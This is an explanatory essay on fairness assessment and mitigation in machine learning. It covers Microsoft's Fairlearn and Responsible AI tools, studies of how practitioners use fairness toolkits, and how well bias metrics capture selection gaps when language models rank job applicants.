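Agarwal and colleagues prove that their method meets the limit on new data only up to a statistical margin of error, which depends on the size of each group. Under standard assumptions, this margin shrinks with the square root of group size, so it is ten times as large for a group of 100 people as for a group of 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small minorities, which may have the most to gain from mitigation.

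Experiments support this for related methods. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks with penalties for disparity and found that the disparity was larger on unseen cases than in training, particularly when there were few training examples. Some of the penalties made this difference larger than it was with ordinary training. Drawing equal numbers from each group for every training step helped. On a reoffending dataset with 2,500 training examples, it reduced one method's gap between men and women in the test data from 2.6 percentage points to 0.3, but another's only from 13.6 to 12.6.

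Those tests used new cases from the same population, but lenders also face changes in the economy. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the racial gap in a credit model's selection rates varied between about 1 and 3 points across test years, and changed most in a simulated recession, when employment became a stronger predictor. Recalibrating the model by group reduced the gap without weakening its predictions. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested Fairlearn's postprocessing algorithm in eight applications, including consumer and agricultural lending, with monitoring for drift. It found both benefits and harms.

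A team can't assume that a 1-point gap at release will stay that small. Measuring the gap again requires new data on the sensitive feature, so a lender that chose reductions to avoid using applicants' sex in its decisions must still record their sex for monitoring.

### What the algorithms leave alone

One limit that Sameki and her co-authors concede is that Fairlearn cannot directly remedy the erasure of a group. This is partly because of how reweighting works. If a group is missing from the training data, there are no examples to give more weight to.

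Omitting due process also has practical consequences. In the credit study, applicants whom the software refuses can get a list of reasons, but they can challenge the result only by reapplying or through a manual review, which is rare. After mitigation equalizes the error rates, the model still refuses roughly one in three creditworthy applicants, who have no better way to challenge the result.

Fairlearn's first mitigation algorithm reduced unfairness in models that sort people into two classes, which Bird and colleagues call "a relatively rare use case". Many companies wanted to predict a quantity or rank a list instead. Some developers do use mitigation. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that methods applied during training were the most common, at 44.8 per cent. But public code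 includes coursework and experiments, so this is weak evidence about systems that make real decisions.

### Trust and the market

Sameki gave InfoQ a commercial reason for a company to give up performance for fairness, which is that a business that loses the trust of "a certain group in the society" will gradually lose out to its competitors. This is plausible for a voice assistant that keeps mishearing people with a particular accent, because they notice the failures and can buy another product. The commercial motive could also decide the choice in a case like the credit study, where the fairer model cost the lender about the same.

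The market argument for fairness holds only if people notice the unfairness, can go elsewhere, and are worth keeping as customers. A refused borrower sees only their own refusal, and it took a file of applications to reveal the 8-point gap. A defendant cannot choose a court with a better risk score. Job applicants may be able to apply elsewhere, but the screening company's customer is the employer. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and claimants could not switch to another welfare office. The pressure came through politics instead, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. In public services and much of hiring, the market will not supply this pressure, so Sameki's case for fairness needs support from law or ethics.

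### Narayanan's criticism

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) includes the Dutch case among many others. Arvind Narayanan is a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the fairness textbook that Fairlearn's maintainers quote. Like Selbst and colleagues, he objects to treating fairness as a property of an algorithm. He also argues that a decade of work in the field has done little to prevent harm, because a model's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

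One of his examples is Kentucky, where introducing risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities. Within any one county, the two groups gained about equally. Adjusting the scores' error rates would not have addressed the reason for the difference.

Narayanan also argues that a model can be harmful even when it shows no disparity. Some employers screen applicants with software that scores video interviews. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate, one such product gave a much higher score. If the bookshelf raised scores equally for men and women, the product would pass a bias audit and still make people perform for software that cannot assess them. Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs, which comparisons within a single system cannot reveal.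 Narayanan calls the fairness correction "a bandage for a bandage" because he regards the software itself as a bandage over broken hiring.

The best reply is that some models affect people's lives more directly than others. In Kentucky, a judge considered the score before deciding what happened to the defendant. In the credit study's scenario, the model refuses applicants automatically, so anyone it wrongly predicts will default loses a loan, and a gap in those errors between men and women means that one group wrongly loses loans more often. Narayanan allows for this. He names a few cases in which evidence of discrimination led to a remedy, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener. He also accepts fairness measures as diagnostics that can point to a problem in the wider system, but he rejects treating them as constraints to satisfy. His objection leaves most of Sameki's advice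 about assessment intact, but it rules out the reductions approach, which works by satisfying a constraint.

A constraint can reduce a disparity and still have unwanted effects. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta had to make the audience that sees each housing advertisement resemble the eligible audience by sex and estimated race. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with Meta's correction switched on for one of each pair. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the correction brought the mismatch from above 10 per cent to below it, as the settlement intended. But across all the pairs, the corrected advertisements reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average and cost 12 per cent more per person reached. In four of six comparisons for one product,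 both groups saw less of the advertisement.

The settlement measured balance by counting showings instead of people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect balance. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did, at a lower cost. The loss therefore came from Meta's design, and fairness did not require it. A lender could similarly add to Sameki's chart, beside each model's gap, the number of creditworthy people in each group the model would refuse.

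## Fairness assessment during model development

Before a team can choose a fix, it has to find out whom its model serves badly and why. In her March 2023 talk, Sameki described this work as a sequence: identify a problem, diagnose its cause, mitigate it, then "track, compare, and validate" the new models. She also wants work before and after these steps. In the interview with InfoQ, she recommended that newcomers look at an impact assessment form, which prompts a team to consider what could go wrong and which demographic groups need attention. She called for monitoring after release so that teams can respond quickly to mistakes they failed to prevent. In the talk, she listed impact assessment and monitoring among the goals of Microsoft's internal standard but did not include them in the sequence.

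### From finding a problem to checking the repair

| Step | What the team does | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Assess impact | Lists possible harms and the groups they could affect | Impact assessment form |
| Identify | Looks for cohorts with high error rates and for gaps between groups | Responsible AI dashboard: error analysis, fairness assessment |
| Diagnose | Looks for a cause in the data or in how the model uses its inputs | Responsible AI dashboard: data explorer, explanations, counterfactuals |
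| Mitigate | Rebalances or adds data, or applies a mitigation algorithm | Responsible AI Mitigations library, Fairlearn |
| Compare | Tests each new model on the same data, cohort by cohort | Responsible AI Tracker |
| Monitor | Watches for failures after release | No specific tool in the talk |

Sameki illustrates the dashboard with a model that predicts whether a house will sell for more than the median price. Error analysis shows that the model is wrong about almost 25 per cent of large old houses but only 6 per cent of large new ones. The data explorer shows that the data include few expensive old houses, which may explain the difference. As a further check, the explanations show that the model relies most on the quality of the finish, the living area and the size of the basement, as someone who knows houses would expect. She concludes that the team should collect more records of expensive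 old houses. Collecting more data of every kind would cost more, and she warns that it can make a model worse for some cohorts.

She addresses the sequence to machine-learning professionals and assigns no steps to anyone else. In the interview she gives stakeholders a say in the trade-off between fairness and performance, and mentions that teams used to work with quality-assurance staff on conventional models. The people a model is used to evaluate enter the process only after the decision, when a lender can tell a refused applicant what change would have led to approval. That may help with the next application, but it gives the applicant no influence over the model. Applicants could have more influence during the impact assessment, because the harms listed there determine which groups and errors the team looks for later.

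Microsoft planned to end support in June 2026 for the older Azure software in its Fairlearn guide. It built Azure's version of the Responsible AI dashboard on the newer software. Teams can run Fairlearn or the open-source dashboard without Azure.

### The income-prediction demonstration

The talk's longest example uses American census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The starting model has an error rate of 21 per cent overall, 38.9 per cent for married people and 6.4 per cent for unmarried people. These figures imply that married people make up about 45 per cent of the test data and account for more than four-fifths of the errors. For married people with more than 11 years of education, the error rate is 58 per cent, so reversing every prediction for this group would reduce it to 42 per cent.

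The data explorer shows that most people in the data earn less than $50,000, but incomes among married people are more evenly split, and most of the educated married cohort earn more than that. The cause was apparently that the model had learned to predict a low income for almost everyone.

A common remedy is to balance the training data so that it includes as many high earners as low earners. The demonstration compares three ways of doing this. The results come from the talk, while the shares of high earners below are approximate and come from the full census file.

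| Training data | High earners among married people | High earners among unmarried people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 7% | 78.9% accurate |
| Balanced as a whole | 72% | 18% | Accuracy up 3.7%, precision down sharply |
| Each cohort balanced separately | 50% | 50% | No worse overall, but worse for unmarried people |
| Only the married cohort balanced | 50% | 7% | Accuracy up 6%, no loss for unmarried people |

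Balancing the data as a whole gives each high earner about three times as much influence. Because most high earners are married, 72 per cent of married people in the balanced training set earn more than $50,000, and the model predicts high incomes for too many of them. This lowers precision, the share of predicted high earners who really are high earners. Balancing each cohort separately instead distorts the data on unmarried people, making high incomes seem about seven times as common among them as they are.

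Balancing only the married cohort avoids both distortions. It raises the share of high earners in that cohort only from 45 to 50 per cent, but the model has just five decision trees, which sort people into broad groups. A small shift can therefore change the prediction for a whole group. Accuracy for the educated married cohort rose from 41.9 per cent to 72 or 73 per cent with the better repairs.

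The comparison supports Sameki's advice to check every cohort after a repair, since the new errors for unmarried people did not show in the overall figure. It is weaker evidence for rebalancing itself. About 24 per cent of people in the census file earn more than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone would be 76 per cent accurate, nearly as accurate as the starting model. Ordinary models with more trees reach about 87 per cent on this dataset, compared with 84 or 85 per cent after the best repair. Sameki told InfoQ that a team should consider whether its model is too simple, but the demonstration does not include a larger one.

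It also does not compare people by race or sex, although the census file records both and the dashboard has a component for such comparisons. This omission matters because the married cohort consists of people listed as "husband" or "wife", and husbands outnumber wives by about eight to one. The repair therefore mainly benefited men. Most of the women were in the unmarried cohort, where performance stayed about the same.

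The repair may even have widened a gap between men and women. Thigpen and Sameki's loan demonstration used similar census records and treated a predicted high income as an approval, and more men than women were approved. If a repair leads the model to predict high incomes for more husbands, it could make the model more accurate and also increase that difference.

The demonstration also gives no purpose for predicting income and includes no consultation with the people whose income the model predicts. Without a purpose, a team cannot tell whether wrongly predicting a low income is worse than wrongly predicting a high one. Sameki's own advice to start from harm would have required answering that question before balancing anything.

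### What practitioners do with fairness toolkits

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) recruited 11 practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each built a model to decide which pupils in Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring. They then tried Fairlearn and a similar IBM toolkit, AI Fairness 360, while thinking aloud.

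Nine of the 11 assumed sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered whether other features might reveal the same information. Their approach matched only the first part of Sameki's advice, which is to leave the feature out of training but keep it for evaluation.

The software also influenced which problem participants chose to solve. Of seven who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to sorting pupils into categories because the toolkits supported that better. Most then copied code from the examples, and only one tried to reason about what the choice of measure or sensitive feature implied. Copying is risky because examples can contain mistakes. Microsoft's sample loan code, for instance, left race and sex in the training data. The hour-long session may have encouraged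 shortcuts, but 14 of 24 respondents to a separate survey question said they would also look for the fastest available solution at work.

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues came closer to testing whether a toolkit makes people think. They interviewed 30 practitioners, 20 of whom had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other 10 worked on a model to predict hospital readmissions, took a tutorial on one of the toolkits, and then worked on a model to predict the use of medical services.

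Before the tutorial, these ten did not naturally consider whether a model's outputs might be unfair. Afterwards they discussed unfair outputs and weighed fairness measures against each other and against accuracy. But Balayn and colleagues saw no sign that toolkits made anyone more or less likely to consider wider harms, such as whether a hospital should use the model at all.

Twelve of the 30 participants used the toolkits uncritically. They either ran every available measure without asking what it meant, or accepted a model once it reached a certain value on measures they had often picked arbitrarily. They included six of the ten people with no experience of fairness work, four of the nine with some, and two of the 11 with the most.

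The tutorial may not have caused all of the improvement, because the researchers also questioned the ten at length about harms. One participant said the discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had. All ten participants who had learned about fairness through contact with researchers or interdisciplinary teams also chose measures that suited the use. Conversation therefore seems to prompt reflection more reliably than software does, which is a reason to ask teams what disaster would look like, as Sameki does, rather than simply give them a library.

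Toolkits have become more common since those interviews. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and found that practitioners rarely knew of fairness toolkits before 2022 but have used and adapted them in daily work since 2023. Many teams now also consider fairness when they first define a problem. Yet more than 120 of the studies report that even people responsible for this work often lack the necessary expertise. Some practitioners fear that with little time and staff, the work will become a "check-the-box" exercise. Companies still tend to involve users only after settling a product's main features.

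The review's first two authors also led the two earlier studies, so it does not independently confirm them. It also relies heavily on practitioners' accounts of their own work, since 106 of the 161 studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, a 2025 interview study with 26 practitioners in 23 countries, suggests that adoption is less advanced elsewhere. Only three reported using explicit fairness metrics, and others relied on rough substitutes or occasional checks.

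Companies might respond by making fairness checks routine. Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 software practitioners and found that habit was the strongest predictor of how often they used fairness toolkits. Expected usefulness best predicted whether they intended to use one, while ease of use and other people's opinions had no significant effect. The link between habit and use is partly circular, since people who use a tool often tend to call it a habit. Routine can ensure that somebody runs the check every time, but it can also lead people to run it without thinking, as the practitioners who worry about box-ticking fear.

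### Why generative AI needs other tests

Conventional assessment depends on test data with known answers. A team hides the answers from the model, collects its predictions and compares them with the answers. Sameki told InfoQ that generative AI needs different tools partly because teams no longer have such data. People can ask a chatbot almost anything, and many different replies may be acceptable. She suggested that stakeholders help write test cases, or that software generate them.

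A team would then measure whether the replies are grounded in reality, reveal personal information or contain stereotypes. Sameki also recommended red teaming, in which people attack a model to find ways around its instructions. Microsoft had already built filters that block sexist, racist and hateful text, but she thought much more evaluation was needed before release.

Sameki called over-reliance "the only danger that I'm seeing" from wider use. She said teams had tested older models carefully, but the new models' abilities impressed people so much that they might skip testing. Teams could also build an application without training a model, so they had fewer chances to examine one.

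Over-reliance explains why a user acts on a false answer, but it covers only some fairness harms. A job applicant who is sceptical of a model can still lose an opportunity because an employer relies on it. Users can also get worse service without trusting the model too much. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes well-documented drops in performance on English slang and dialects, and larger drops between languages.

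Sameki's later work covers a wider range of risks. At Microsoft she has led work on tools to detect false statements, harmful content and leaks of personal data. In 2024 she, Krishnaram Kenthapadi and Ankur Taly published *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models*, a survey that covers bias alongside other concerns such as false statements, manipulative content, security and copyright.

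This broader agenda can neglect allocation harm. The speaker at PyCon DE who criticized off-the-shelf checks compared older toolkits, including Fairlearn, with newer libraries for evaluating language models, which mostly look for stereotypes and toxic language and do little to assess whether a system as a whole is biased. *Reflections and New Directions* likewise notes that allocation harm in language models has historically lacked standard benchmarks. An employer who uses a language model to rank applicants could therefore run modern tests without learning how the model affects who gets interviews.

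For this kind of use, Sameki's claim that generative AI needs different tools is too broad. The employer can still compare selection rates without having correct answers to check against.

### Language models that rank people

The employer still has to choose a measure that fits how it will use the model. Hannah Chen explains in *The Mismeasure of Man and Models* that audits of language models often examine predictions without considering how people will use them to make decisions. A common method compares the average score a model gives each group, but when places are scarce, groups with equal averages can be selected at very different rates.

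Suppose a model scores four applicants from each of two groups, and the employer interviews the top three. Group A's scores are 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.20, while everyone in group B scores 0.65. Both groups average 0.65, so the usual comparison of averages shows no bias, but all three interviews go to group A.

Chen, who now publishes as Hannah Cyberey, tested how often this matters. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) gave ten language models two tasks. In one, the models judged invented résumés for four jobs, with names suggesting different combinations of sex and race. In the other, they graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries. The researchers ranked the candidates by the models' scores, simulated many rounds of selection, and checked whether common bias measures predicted the resulting gaps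 in selection rates.

For essays, the difference in average scores predicted the gaps well, with a correlation of 0.89. For résumés the correlation was only 0.13, and measures that compare the whole distribution of scores did no better. The résumé scores were more lopsided and had more extreme values, which probably explains the weaker correlation. Common measures also tended to rank some of the more biased models as fairer, so an employer using them could have chosen a more biased model.

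Cyberey and colleagues propose rank-biserial correlation instead. It compares every candidate in group A with every candidate in group B, and subtracts the share of pairs in which the model prefers group B's candidate from the share in which it prefers group A's. In the example with three interviews, the model prefers group A's candidate in 12 of 16 pairs and group B's in four, so the result is 0.5 and the bias is visible. The measure's correlation with the gaps in selection rates was 0.86 for résumés and 0.94 for essays.

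It does well partly because it uses the models' rankings, which also determined who was selected. It can still mislead when very few people are chosen. If group A's scores were 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and everyone in group B scored 0.50, the measure would be −0.5, suggesting an advantage for group B. But an employer with only one place would give it to the person in group A who scored 0.90.

An employer that knows how many people it will interview can avoid this problem by simulating the selection and comparing the groups' selection rates. Fairlearn can make that comparison if the employer gives it the shortlist instead of the scores.
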